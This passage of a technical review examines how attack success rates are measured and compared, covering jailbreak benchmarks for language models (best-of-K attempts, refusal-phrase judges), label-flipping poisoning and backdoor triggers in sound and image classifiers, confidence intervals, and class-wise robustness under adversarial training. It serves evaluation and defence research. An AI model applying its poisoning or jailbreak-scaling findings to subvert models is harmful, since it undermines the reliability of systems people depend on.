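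The success rate of a targeted attack also depends on whether it counts inputs that already belong to the target class. *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) defines a targeted rate, the probability that an attacked scene gets the target label, and an untargeted rate, the probability that it gets any wrong label. Neither requires that the classifier was right before the attack. If the test set includes inputs from the target class, correct labels for them can count as targeted successes. With ten equal classes, a perfect classifier that the attack didn't affect would then have a targeted ASR of 10%.

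Restricting the rate to one source class avoids this. *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems* (2024) tests a poisoned system for spoken commands and counts how many "activate" commands it labels "deactivate" when a car horn sounds. This rate is one cell of the confusion matrix under attack, divided by its row total. The same calculation on the clean matrix gives the baseline. Unattacked systems in that study mislabelled at most 1.5% of commands, so ordinary errors add little to the rate. But in the CIFAR-10 experiment by Tolpegin and colleagues, the clean model already labelled 20% of dogs as cats, so an ASR of 20% for that attack would have shown no increase over the clean model.

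### How many attempts each input gets

Even two studies with the same denominator may not be comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparisons of success rates often don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. They write about attempts to make language models comply with harmful requests, but much of their argument also applies to classifiers. In their view, two rates are comparable only if they accurately measure quantities that it makes sense to compare. They liken many published comparisons to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

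One of their examples is a published comparison with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method generated 392 responses per request and picked the most promising one, while the second generated only one. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much this can matter. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

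1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90 attempts, even though each attempt is no more effective.

Nguyen and colleagues caution that the formula may not fit attacks that learn from earlier attempts, or inputs that differ in difficulty. Differences in difficulty matter for classifiers because, with an average success rate of 1% per attempt, 90 attempts succeed on about 60% of inputs if every input has a 1% chance, but on only 1% if the attack always works on one input in a hundred and never on the rest. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the single-attempt rate stayed near 20% under most settings of a language model, while the rate for the best of 49 attempts varied widely. The best-of-49 rate was higher under settings where fewer requests had almost no chance of success.

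An ordinary classifier always gives the same input the same label, so repeating an attack unchanged achieves nothing. But an attack can try many rewrites of a sentence or many starting points for a perturbation. The word-replacement attack on BanglaBERT ran about ten times per text. If a success in any of ten independent runs counted, a success rate of 2.9% per run would be enough to produce its ASR of 25.6% on the external texts. The paraphrase attack, whose ASR was 12.8%, could then be more effective per rewritten text.

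Additional attempts also make relative differences between classes look smaller. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success on positive texts and a 5% chance on neutral ones, neutral texts are five times as vulnerable to a single attempt. After 90 attempts, the success rates are 60% for positive texts and 99% for neutral ones. A comparison between classes therefore needs to include the number of attempts and, ideally, the success rates after one, ten and 90.

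### What counts as a success

The definition of success can matter even more than the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues scored one method at 96.0% when they checked whether responses lacked certain refusal phrases, and at 2.7% when another model judged whether the responses answered the request. Success is simpler to check for a classifier, because one only has to compare the predicted label with the true one. But this works only if the attack leaves the true label unchanged, which is far from certain when it rewrites a sentence.

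*destroR* concedes that one of its successful paraphrases changed the meaning of the original. If a rewrite turns a complaint into praise and the classifier correctly labels it positive, the attack success rate (ASR) still counts that answer as an error. An automatic similarity score filters the rewrites in the larger benchmark, but the paper says that human annotators have not yet checked them. If 5% of all rewrites changed the sentiment and the classifier labelled each of them correctly, five percentage points of a 12.8% ASR would be correct answers. Such cases could well be more common among neutral texts, which need only a slight shift in tone to become positive or negative. The neutral class would then appear more vulnerable than it is.

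Chouldechova and colleagues work out how errors in judging success distort a comparison. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes recognised) × α + (share of failures taken for successes) × (1 − α)

In their example, attacks on two systems truly succeed half the time, and the judging method is 80% accurate on both. But the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the method misses more successes than it wrongly counts on the first system and does the reverse on the second. The method's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to make success rates comparable. Someone comparing classes would need people to check a sample of rewritten texts from each class.

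*destroR* reports that the word-replacement attack on BanglaBERT has an ASR of 26% to 31% in one experiment and 0.0% in the larger benchmark. The researchers attribute the near-zero rates to adversarial training, saying that replacing words rarely changes the label once a model has been trained on attacked Bangla texts. They may be right, but the datasets and trained classifiers also differ, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

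According to Chouldechova and colleagues, readers often can't correct such problems afterwards unless the researchers logged their data in great detail. The larger Bangla benchmark records the original and rewritten versions of every attacked text, the predictions, the number of queries and whether the attack succeeded. A reader who knew the true class of each text and how many texts the model misclassified before the attack could use these records to compute any of the success rates above, for all texts or for a single class.

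## A vehicle-sound classifier with no baseline for trucks

A high success rate against one class means little if the classifier made the same errors before the attack. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a preprint by the technology chief of a venture firm, reports that an attacker made a classifier of traffic sounds miss nearly every truck by relabelling 48 recordings, with no detectable change in accuracy. It gives no baseline for trucks, so the classifier may already have been missing them.

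The classifier is a small neural network that takes spectrograms, pictures of a sound's frequencies over time, as input. The experiment used about 9,600 clips in six classes from *MELAUDIS*, a collection of Melbourne street sounds. Cars made up 84.4% of the clips and trucks 2.7%, or about 259 clips. After the attacker relabelled 48 truck clips as cars, the network misclassified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set. The preprint reports this figure as its attack success rate (ASR). Accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

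The preprint describes the attack as 0.5% corruption, because 48 is 0.5% of 9,600. But the 48 relabelled clips are 18.5% of all the truck clips, and a larger share of the truck clips used for training, since some had to go into the test set. If 15% to 30% of the clips were kept out of training, the attacker changed 22% to 27% of the truck labels used for training.

### How much accuracy a rare class can cost

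The author argues that such attacks are inherently stealthy. If a classifier gets every example of a class wrong, its accuracy falls by at most that class's share of the data. For trucks, that share is smaller than the variation in accuracy between training runs. Monitoring accuracy would then be "provably insufficient", whatever the network or the attack.

The bound follows because accuracy equals weighted recall. If recall on the other five classes doesn't change,

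fall in accuracy = test share of trucks × (clean truck recall − truck recall under attack)

An ASR of 95.7% leaves a truck recall of 4.3%. If clean recall was 100%, accuracy should fall by 2.7 × 0.957 = 2.6 points. If it was 50%, accuracy should fall by 1.2 points, and if it was 10%, by 0.15 points. The largest possible fall is the class's share, 2.7 points, which would require the clean model to recognise every truck and the poisoned one to recognise none.

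The 2.7-point bound holds only if the attack does not reduce accuracy on the other classes. Relabelling trucks as cars might also teach the network to call buses cars, and overall accuracy could then fall by more than 2.7 points. The bound also depends on the share of trucks in the test set, which can differ from their share in the training data.

With those corrections the argument is sound, and it matters most for rare classes. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026) describes a malware detector trained on malicious files labeled "benign". In one setting its accuracy was 92.56%, its recall for malware 86.03% and its false-positive rate 0.92%. These figures are consistent only if about half of the test files were malware. A one-point fall in malware recall would then lower accuracy by half a point, about 18 times as much as a one-point fall in truck recall does.

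### Two clean models with the same accuracy

Whether the experiment demonstrates a stealthy attack is a different question. Always answering "car" would give an accuracy of 84.4%, so the clean network was only 3.2 points above the majority baseline. (A summary of *MELAUDIS*, the paper that introduced the recordings, gives 82.84% for a network of the same general type. If cars were equally common in that test, this would be below the baseline.)

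If the clean network had recognised most trucks, misclassifying about 95% of them should have lowered accuracy by roughly 2.5 points, but accuracy didn't change. To see how this could happen, suppose the test set held 15% of the clips. It would then have 1,440 clips, including 1,215 cars and 39 trucks, and an accuracy of 87.6% would mean 1,261 correct answers. The numbers below are invented to match those totals.

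| | Cars right (of 1,215) | Trucks right (of 39) | Others right (of 186) | All right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model A | 1,200 | 2 | 59 | 1,261 |
| Clean model B | 1,163 | 39 | 59 | 1,261 |
| Either model after poisoning | 1,200 | 2 | 59 | 1,261 |

Model A already missed 37 of the 39 trucks before the attack, so the attack achieved nothing. Model B recognised every truck before the attack and missed 37 after it, but it also correctly classified 37 cars that it had previously got wrong. Both models have the same accuracy and ASR after the attack.

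Model B is plausible, because relabelling trucks could well raise the recall of cars, as relabelling dogs did for cats in the CIFAR-10 experiment. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in a classifier that separates network attacks from harmless traffic. Training it on attacks labelled "benign" made it predict "benign" more often, which let attacks through but also reduced false alarms. If model B had classified all 37 of its regained cars as trucks before the attack, its clean precision for trucks could have been at most 39/76, or 51%.

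Variation between training runs could also have hidden the loss. With three clean and three poisoned runs, and a standard deviation of σ between runs, the difference in average accuracy has a standard error of about 0.8σ. A loss of 2.6 points would be within two standard errors if σ were 1.6 points or more. The author says that the variation between runs exceeds the share of trucks. But if σ were 3 points, about one clean run in six would have an accuracy below 84.6%, close to the accuracy of always answering "car". Three runs of such a network could hardly reveal any change in accuracy, so finding none would be weak evidence that the attack is stealthy.

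Low recall on trucks before the attack seems the most likely explanation, because the attack left roughly three quarters of the truck labels unchanged. If the training data contain t truck clips and c car clips of a particular kind of sound, a network that follows the majority will predict "truck" when t is greater than c. After an attacker relabels a quarter of the trucks at random as cars, 0.75t clips are labelled "truck" and c + 0.25t are labelled "car", so the network will still predict "truck" if t is greater than 2c. The attack therefore changes the prediction only for sounds where trucks outnumber cars by less than two to one. A network that could clearly recognise most trucks before the attack should still have recognised most of them afterwards.

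Real networks don't always follow this rule. The intrusion classifier detected every attack in the test set when 113 of the 1,134 attack labels in its training data were wrong, but missed 38.7% of those attacks when 170 were wrong. Recall can evidently drop abruptly, but a fall from near-perfect recall to 4.3% would be much larger than this one.

A confusion matrix for the clean model would distinguish between A and B. Its truck row would show how many of the 39 trucks the network classified correctly, and its truck column would show how many cars the network classified as trucks. The author would need to print the matrices for all six runs to rule out ordinary variation between runs.

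The individual predictions would be more useful still. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) recommends McNemar's test for comparing two classifiers on the same test set. The test uses only the inputs on which exactly one of the two is right. If b inputs went from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. For model B, the statistic over all clips is 0, because 37 losses cancel 37 gains. Over the trucks alone it is 37. (The test compares two finished models, so it doesn't show whether another training run would give the same result.)

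### A clean success rate of "about 0%"

The preprint gives a baseline of sorts, a clean ASR of about 0%. Taken literally, this means the clean network recognised almost every truck. That would rule out model A, and about 37 other clips would have had to go from wrong to right to keep accuracy at 87.6%, a gain the preprint doesn't report. Perhaps the author set the clean rate to zero because there was no attack that could succeed, without counting the trucks the clean network missed.

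Even a count of 0 out of 39 would leave some doubt about the true rate. The usual confidence interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, has no width at 0% or 100%, as *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out. The Wilson interval avoids this problem and would run from 0% to 9%.

The missing baseline also affects the preprint's second experiment, a backdoor attack. A backdoor makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer when the input contains a trigger, in this case a small patch on the spectrogram. The poisoned network misclassified 94.87% of the trucks with the trigger and the same share without it. The author concludes that the trigger is redundant when the attacked class is rare, since the wrong labels alone are enough. But model A, without any poisoning, would also miss about 95% of trucks with or without the trigger.

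*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) handles this better. Dey and Islam study a backdoor that an attacker installs by changing 1,500 of the 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10, without altering the images. For each pair of classes, they also train a model on correct labels and measure how often it makes the error the attacker wants. They call this rate the clean-label floor. They measure both this floor and the backdoored model's error rate on the 1,000 test images of the attacked class, with the trigger added.

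The clean model labelled 0.1% of trucks as deer, or one image, and 6.1% of dogs as cats, or 61 images. After poisoning, 99.7% of trucks were labelled deer, so almost all of that success rate is due to the attack. The clean model's error rate also affects how to judge a defence. A defence that left an attack success rate of 6% on dogs would have removed the attack completely, but the same rate on trucks would mean 60 images labelled deer, compared with one for the clean model.

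The floor leaves out other mistakes, such as trucks labelled as cars, so it can't replace clean recall. It also applies to images with the trigger, whereas the accuracies of 92.57% before poisoning and 89.47% after it apply to images without one. But if the report of the vehicle-sound experiment had included the floor, readers could have told model A from model B by that figure alone.

A report can also give accuracy separately for the classes that the attack should affect and those that it shouldn't. *Dirty and Clean-Label attack detection using GAN discriminators* (2025) plots overall accuracy, accuracy on the poisoned class, accuracy on the other classes and ASR against the number of poisoned training images. In such plots, model A's accuracy on trucks would be low throughout, while model B's would fall as its accuracy on the other classes rose.

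### A confidence interval for 37 of 39 trucks

The preprint reports 94.87% to two decimals, but the figure comes from very few trucks. It equals 37/39, which would fit a test set with 15% of the clips, or 74/78, which would fit one with 30%. If there were 39 trucks, one more correct answer would have lowered the rate to 92.3%.

To find out how much such a rate could differ from the true one, one can ask which true rates θ would make the observed rate p unsurprising. If each of n trucks is an independent draw, p has a standard error of √(θ(1 − θ)/n). The Wilson interval contains every θ that lies within 1.96 of these standard errors of p, which means

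(p − θ)² ≤ 1.96² × θ(1 − θ)/n

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) derives the interval this way. Solving the quadratic equation gives its two ends:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 37 of 39, p is 0.9487 and z²/n is 0.0985. The centre of the interval is 0.9980/1.0985 = 0.908 and the half-width is 0.0850/1.0985 = 0.077, so the interval runs from 83.1% to 98.6%. For 74 of 78 it runs from 87.5% to 98.0%. The usual interval for 37 of 39 would run from 87.9% to 101.8%, although no rate can exceed 100%.

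The n in the formula is the number of trucks, not the 1,440 clips in the test set. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about recall and shows the effect of class size. At 88% recall, the Wilson interval is 83.8% to 91.2% with 300 inputs in the class, and 71.9% to 95.5% with 30. In Dey and Islam's experiment, 997 successes on 1,000 trucks would give an interval of 99.1% to 99.9%.

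Even at the lower end of the interval, the poisoned sound classifier misses five out of six trucks, so the uncertainty doesn't change the conclusion that it misses most of them. The uncertainty matters more for comparisons, such as between this attack and one with an ASR of 85%, or between two defences tested on the same 39 trucks.

### Three training runs and 39 test clips

The preprint gives its own 95% interval of 88% to 100% over three seeds (training runs with different random choices). The abstract puts this interval next to the clean accuracy of 87.6%, but 87.6% lies outside it, so the interval must be for the attack success rate of 95.7%.

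An interval over seeds is based on how much the runs differ. With only three runs, it extends 4.30 standard errors either side of the mean instead of 1.96, because three values give a poor estimate of how much runs vary. If the networks had missed 36, 38 and 38 of 39 trucks, for example, the mean would be 95.7% and the interval would run from 88.4% to 103.1%. With the upper end cut off at 100%, these match the published figures, though other counts might too.

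That interval looks much like the Wilson interval, but it estimates how much the average success rate on these particular trucks would vary if someone trained the network again. The Wilson interval estimates how much one trained network's success rate would vary on other trucks of the same kind. Running more seeds narrows the first interval, but narrowing the Wilson interval requires more test trucks.

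Variation between seeds can be far larger or far smaller than variation from the choice of test samples. *Binary Image-Based Intrusion Detection for Operational Technology Networks* (2026) reports class recalls over ten seeds for a detector of attacks on industrial networks. For one type of attack, recall was 94.6% with a standard deviation of 0.0, so an interval over seeds would have almost no width, even though recall could still differ on new examples. For normal traffic, recall was 94.1% on 1,074,707 test samples. The standard deviation between seeds was 2.27 points, about a hundred times the standard error from the choice of samples, which is only about 0.02 points if the samples are independent.

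Pooling the runs doesn't solve the problem. 112 misses out of 117 would give a Wilson interval from 90% to 98%, but if all three runs used the same test set, there were still only 39 different trucks. The same one or two trucks may have been classified correctly every time. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) criticises average success rates for hiding such differences between test inputs. A list of how often each truck was misclassified over the three runs would be short enough to print.

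Neither the interval over seeds nor the interval over test images covers a change in the setup. When Dey and Islam repeated a published backdoor attack with a different trigger, their ASR was 32.4% instead of the published 99.9%. Clean accuracy was almost identical, at 89.94% and 89.91%.

The Wilson interval also assumes that the 39 truck clips are independent, but clips recorded at the same roadside may share a vehicle or background noise. *Performance metrics in machine learning* handles a similar problem in data from human participants by resampling whole participants instead of single cases. For street sounds, one could resample recording locations, because *MELAUDIS* sorts its vehicle clips into 20 folders by collection point. With 39 truck clips spread over those folders, many folders would contribute only one or two.

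## Adversarially trained image classifiers and their weakest classes

The vehicle-sound preprint does not make clear how many trucks its classifier recognised before the attack. Researchers who defend image classifiers against evasion, by contrast, have published the recall of every class on clean and attacked images. These figures show that a defence can leave some classes almost unprotected even when all classes are equally common.

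Adversarial training is a defence in which a network learns from images that an attack has altered. The attack changes each training image to raise the network's error as much as it can within a limit. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small gradient steps and brings the image back within the limit after each one. For CIFAR-10, the limit is usually a change of 8 per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255.

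The ten classes of CIFAR-10 are equally common, so a model's robust accuracy is the unweighted mean of their recalls under attack. Most of these papers call a class's recall under attack its class-wise robust accuracy.

### Cats and automobiles

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 in both ways. The table converts their error rates into recall. (Their text and tables differ by up to two points on cats.)

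| Class | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| All ten classes | about 93% | 84.5% | 43.6% |

On clean images, the accuracy gap between automobiles and cats was 9.5 points after ordinary training and 28.7 points after adversarial training. Under attack, the adversarially trained network had a gap of 48.4 points. The ordinary network had no gap under attack because it misclassified every image.

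More than half of the 48.4-point gap between cats and automobiles comes from errors on clean images. Xu and colleagues split the error under attack into images that the network already gets wrong and images that it gets wrong only when attacked. These are 34.8% and 47.9% for cats, and 6.1% and 28.2% for automobiles. The attack succeeds on 73% of the cat images and 30% of the automobile images that the network otherwise gets right.

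Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found much the same in a preregistered study, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*. On clean images, accuracy on the worst class was about 9 points below the average after ordinary training and about 30 points below it after adversarial training. Under attack, accuracy on cats was more than 30 points below the average of 48.8%.

Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, extended the comparison to six image collections. The largest gap between classes was 6 points on MNIST (handwritten digits), 40 to 50 points on four others, and 80 points among 12 ImageNet classes. They also tested four versions of adversarial training against five attacks on CIFAR-10. Automobiles had the highest recall and cats the lowest in all 20 combinations.

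This consistency suggests that the images matter more than the details of training. Benz and colleagues support this by comparing how far each class lies above or below the average in different networks. On CIFAR-10, these deviations were nearly the same for every pair of networks they tested, with a cosine similarity above 0.93 (1 would mean proportional deviations). On MNIST, two simple networks had a similarity of only 0.64, so the weakest digit may depend more on the network.

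### Three explanations for weak classes

Some classes look alike. Tian and colleagues attacked all 1,000 test images of cats, and the network labelled 262 as cats, 254 as dogs, 139 as frogs, 113 as deer, 82 as birds, 53 as horses and 97 as vehicles. Of the misclassified cats, 87% were labelled as another animal. The attack computes a separate change for each image, which can move it to whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, whereas the universal perturbations push most images into a dominant class.

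To test how much one similar class matters, Tian and colleagues removed dogs from the training data and retrained the network. Of 200 cat images that an attack had caused the original network to classify as dogs, the new network classified 119 correctly under attack. It still misclassified the other 81, so the presence of dogs in the training data explains only part of the network's weakness on cats.

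Xu and colleagues instead emphasise that some classes are harder to learn. To test whether the gap widens merely because adversarially trained networks make more errors overall, they study two classes whose points form clouds around opposite centres. One cloud is more spread out, so even the best straight boundary misclassifies more of its points. When an attack can move every point some distance towards the other class, the most robust boundary lies closer to the spread-out class. On clean data, that class then has more errors than before, and the compact class has fewer.

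In one of their illustrations, the centres are (2, 2) and (−2, −2), the variances are 2 and 1, and the attack can change each coordinate by 0.5. The best ordinary boundary misclassifies 1.1% of the harder class and 0.8% of the easier one. The best boundary against the attack misclassifies 1.5% and 0.5%. The average error rises only from 0.94% to 0.99%, but the harder class's error rate goes from one and a half times the easier class's to three times.

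A gap can therefore widen without a substantial fall in average accuracy. It is less clear whether this happened on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training tripled the clean error on cats and slightly more than tripled it on automobiles, from 1.8% to 6.1%. Tripling every error rate would have widened the gap between the two classes from 9.5 to 28.5 points, which is almost exactly the gap measured after adversarial training.

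Tian and colleagues add that stronger attacks further reduce recall mainly in weak classes, perhaps because many images in those classes lie close to the boundary with another class. When they replaced a single gradient step with PGD, recall under attack fell by 16.2 points for cats and 9.6 for automobiles. But over all ten classes, the difference between weak and other classes is small. The four classes with below-average recall lost 14.3 points on average, and the other six lost 12.7. Frogs, whose recall had been well above average, lost 16.5.

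The choice of attack can still change which class looks weak. PGD is less effective when a network spreads its confidence over many classes, because no direction stands out. Tian and colleagues sharpened the network's outputs before computing each step. Against one of the four defences, this lowered robust accuracy from 60.7% to 50.4%, but recall fell by 24.9 points for deer and only 3.6 for horses. Deer had higher recall than birds under ordinary PGD (47.9% against 41.0%) but lower recall under the sharpened version (23.0% against 33.3%).

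### Whether a higher average means a wider gap

Ma and colleagues (2022) argued that average robustness trades off against equality between classes, so raising the average also raises the variance between classes. They proposed penalizing the variance of the class errors during training, according to *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

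Tian and colleagues' results don't show a consistent trade-off between average recall and equality between classes. Under PGD, the average recall of their four defences ranged from 52.1% to 60.7%, but the variance between classes was 224 (in squared percentage points) for the defence with the lowest average and 225 for the one with the highest. The other two had larger variances. Variance is a poor measure of fairness when robustness is low. Xu and colleagues' ordinary network has a variance of zero under attack because it misclassifies every image, so almost any improvement would make its classes less equal.

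In the most recent study, *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) examined 22 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of models built to withstand attacks. They measured the gap between each model's output for the right class and its output for the next most likely one, without attacking the models. From this gap they calculated a guaranteed minimum size for any perturbation that could change the label, with zero for an image the model already gets wrong. A class's score is the average of these minimums over its images, so it measures perturbation size and can't be read as recall.

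Cats had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and dogs in the other four. The gap between the best and worst classes tended to be larger in models with a higher average score, which Shah and colleagues interpret as a tension between robustness and fairness.

The paper's table gives reasons to doubt this. The five models with the highest average scores also have the five highest worst-class scores. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores, is 0.105 to 0.142 for those five models and 0.192 to 0.327 for the six with the lowest averages.

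The model that Shah and colleagues call the fairest has the smallest difference between classes because all its scores are low, at 0.047 for dogs and 0.158 for its best classes. The model with the highest average scores 0.335 for cats and 0.654 for automobiles. Its classes differ by almost three times as much, but even its cats have a better guarantee than any class of the "fairest" model. (These scores also depend on how confident a model's outputs are, which can enlarge both the average and the differences.)

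### Ranking by the average or the worst class

RobustBench ranks models by average accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. This is reasonable because every model faces the same attacks, and the average over 10,000 test images has a standard error of at most 0.5 points. A single class has 1,000 images, so its recall has a standard error of up to 1.6 points. Zhao and colleagues note that worst-class accuracy also fluctuates considerably during training, so a model's result can depend on when its developers stopped it.

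Benz and colleagues object that the average can give a false sense of robustness, because an attacker may concentrate on the most vulnerable class. An attacker would succeed against Xu and colleagues' model on 56% of images overall, counting those the model already gets wrong, but on 83% of cat images. Benz and colleagues also note that the vulnerable class may be the one that matters most, such as people in front of a self-driving car.

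Attackers often can't choose the class freely, which is a reason to report recall for every class rather than only the average. Someone who wants a car to miss a pedestrian has to attack images of pedestrians, even if the car's classifier is worse at recognising bicycles, and the average doesn't give the recall for pedestrians. Listing every class takes a single line for CIFAR-10.

Another objection is that the lowest of many noisy figures is usually too low. Even if all classes were equally robust, some would do worse than others by chance, and worst-class accuracy picks out the unluckiest. Suppose that the true recall is 50% for every class. The lowest measured recall would then be, on average:

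| Test set | Classes | Images per class | Lowest measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1,000 | 48% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 100 | 38% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 50 | 27% |

The objection is weak for CIFAR-10, where the bias is about two points and cats are 26 points below the average in Xu and colleagues' model. Chance also wouldn't make cats the weakest class in so many different models.

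Sampling error is a serious problem for worst-class scores on ImageNet. Shah and colleagues report two ImageNet models whose worst class has a score of zero, and conclude that good average robustness guarantees nothing for individual classes. But their formula for the sampling error, which allows for all classes at once, gives an error of up to 0.41 for ImageNet, with 1,000 classes of 50 images each, compared with 0.07 for CIFAR-10. Even on CIFAR-10, seven of the 17 worst-class scores are smaller than that error. The formula is deliberately cautious, and the same ImageNet class came last in three of the five models, so that class probably is unusually weak, but the scores of exactly zero are much less informative.

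For CIFAR-100, Zhao and colleagues report a figure for the weakest tenth of the classes instead of the single weakest, which makes the figure more stable. Using the same test images to find the weakest class and to measure its recall biases the result. Researchers could remove this bias by using half of the images to find the class and the other half to measure its recall, although each half would give a less precise result.

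### Raising the worst class

Improving recall for the weakest class can reduce it for the others. Benz and colleagues gave more weight in training to classes with below-average accuracy. Under attack, recall for cats rose by about 7 points, but average recall across all ten classes fell from 48.8% to 40.2%. The other nine classes must have lost an average of about ten points.

Xu and colleagues obtained a better result by also training the weak classes on larger perturbations. Their best version raised accuracy under attack from 17.3% to 30.5% for the worst class and from 43.6% to 47.3% on average, while average accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 points. They found extra weight alone didn't help enough. When they gave more weight to keeping predictions for deer stable under attack, the attack succeeded less often on deer, but the network misclassified more clean images of deer.

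Zhao and colleagues compared eleven methods on CIFAR-10, all with ResNet-18 networks. The first four in the table aim at overall robustness, and the other seven try to strengthen weak classes. FRL is Xu and colleagues' method, BAT comes from *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022), and ABSLD is Zhao and colleagues' own. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Clean average | Clean worst class | AutoAttack average | AutoAttack worst class |
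|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.03 | 63.90 | 46.44 | 16.80 |
| TRADES | 81.45 | 67.60 | 48.17 | 25.90 |
| RSLAD | 82.94 | 66.30 | 51.25 | 25.50 |
| AdaAD | 84.73 | 68.10 | 50.91 | 24.70 |
| FRL | 82.29 | 64.60 | 46.54 | 28.10 |
| BAT | 86.72 | 72.30 | 48.18 | 20.70 |
| CFA | 78.64 | 63.60 | 50.37 | 26.70 |
| WAT | 81.07 | 69.40 | 45.97 | 29.50 |
| DAFA | 82.12 | 67.60 | 48.05 | 29.00 |
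| Fair-ARD | 83.81 | 69.40 | 47.97 | 25.10 |
| ABSLD | 83.04 | 68.10 | 50.25 | 31.00 |

Standard adversarial training and FRL have almost the same average accuracy under attack, but their worst-class accuracies differ by 11.3 points. A leaderboard that gave only the average would show them as nearly equal. RSLAD has the highest average but comes seventh on worst-class accuracy, while WAT has the lowest average but comes second. Clean figures can also mislead, since BAT has the highest worst-class accuracy on clean images but the second-lowest under attack.

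ABSLD's average accuracy is one point lower than RSLAD's, but its accuracy on the worst class is 5.5 points higher. If the two methods had been tested on separate images, the difference in the average would be about 1.4 standard errors and the difference in the worst class 2.7, so the evidence for the gain is stronger than the evidence for the loss. But the table has only one value per method and doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. Zhao and colleagues also chose which stage of training to evaluate using a score that includes worst-class accuracy. They did this for every method, which makes the comparison fairer. But if they used the test images to choose, all the worst-class figures are somewhat too high.

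ABSLD trains a small network on the outputs of a larger robust one. These outputs assign some probability to every class, and ABSLD makes the probabilities more concentrated for classes on which the small network does badly. In a simpler experiment with the same idea, recall under attack for the two hardest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%. Average recall across all ten classes rose from 52.12% to 52.36%, so the other eight lost only about 1.5 points each on average.

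*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) and *FERD* (2025) also try to improve average robustness and equality between classes together. The first reports large gains on cats and deer, with slight losses in some of the strong classes. The weakest classes remain far behind, though. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, the best accuracy under AutoAttack for the weakest tenth of the classes was 5.6%, again with ABSLD, whose average was 25.4%.

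### Inputs that enter a class

All of these figures are recalls, and a class with high recall can still have low precision. When Benz and colleagues added random noise to the images, the network had far higher recall for class 7 (frogs, in the usual order of the classes) than for any other class, but it also labelled many images from other classes as frogs.

The same problem can affect attempts to protect an important class. In another experiment, without an attack, Benz and colleagues gave errors on cats 100 times their normal weight in training. Recall for cats rose from 83.7% to 97.0%, but overall accuracy fell from 92.9% to 60.9%. The network therefore misclassified about 3,880 of the 9,000 images that don't show cats. If it labelled all of those as cats, its precision for cats was 20%.

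*Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* distinguishes between how easily an attack can move images out of each class and how often the attacked images are classified into each class. Its training method is meant to even out both.

Bosman, Münz and colleagues measure the two directions separately in *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*. They use a verifier, a program that can prove that no perturbation up to a certain size changes a network's prediction. For each image, they search for the largest size at which the proof succeeds. The sizes for all the images in a class form its robustness distribution, which gives the class's recall at any perturbation limit, whereas ordinary robust accuracy applies to only one limit.

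In what Bosman and colleagues call one-to-any verification, the image must stay in its own class, and they relate the result to recall. In one-to-one verification, the image must not enter one particular other class, and they relate the result to the confusion matrix. The distinction is useful when some mistakes are worse than others. They point out that misreading a 130 km/h sign as a stop sign is more dangerous than misreading it as a 120 km/h sign.

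One-to-one results could also give a lower limit on precision under attack. Take the class's own images that can't leave it and divide their number by that number plus all images of other classes that can enter it. This would require one-to-one results for every other class with the same target. Bosman and colleagues tested only images of the digit 9, against each of the other nine digits, which corresponds to one row of the confusion matrix. Precision needs a column. (The cells of such a matrix also wouldn't add up to the number of images, because an attacker may be able to push the same image into several classes.)

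The comparison covered three networks, using 100 test images of each digit. In most cases, robustness differed significantly between digits, and the ranking of the networks depended on the perturbation limit. With changes of up to 0.012 on a scale of 0 to 1, one network had a robust accuracy of 94.8% and another had 93.9%. At 0.04, the first fell to 40.4% and the second to 71.9%.

The 93.9% can't include all the test images, since that network classified only 93.5% of them correctly without an attack. Bosman and colleagues say their definition excludes images misclassified from the start. Over all 1,000 images, the two accuracies at the smaller limit would be about 92.4% and 87.8%. The omission affects some digits much more than others. The second network misclassified 17 of the 100 eights before any attack but none of the zeros, so its recall for eights can't exceed 83% at any limit.

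## Intrusion detectors facing rare attacks

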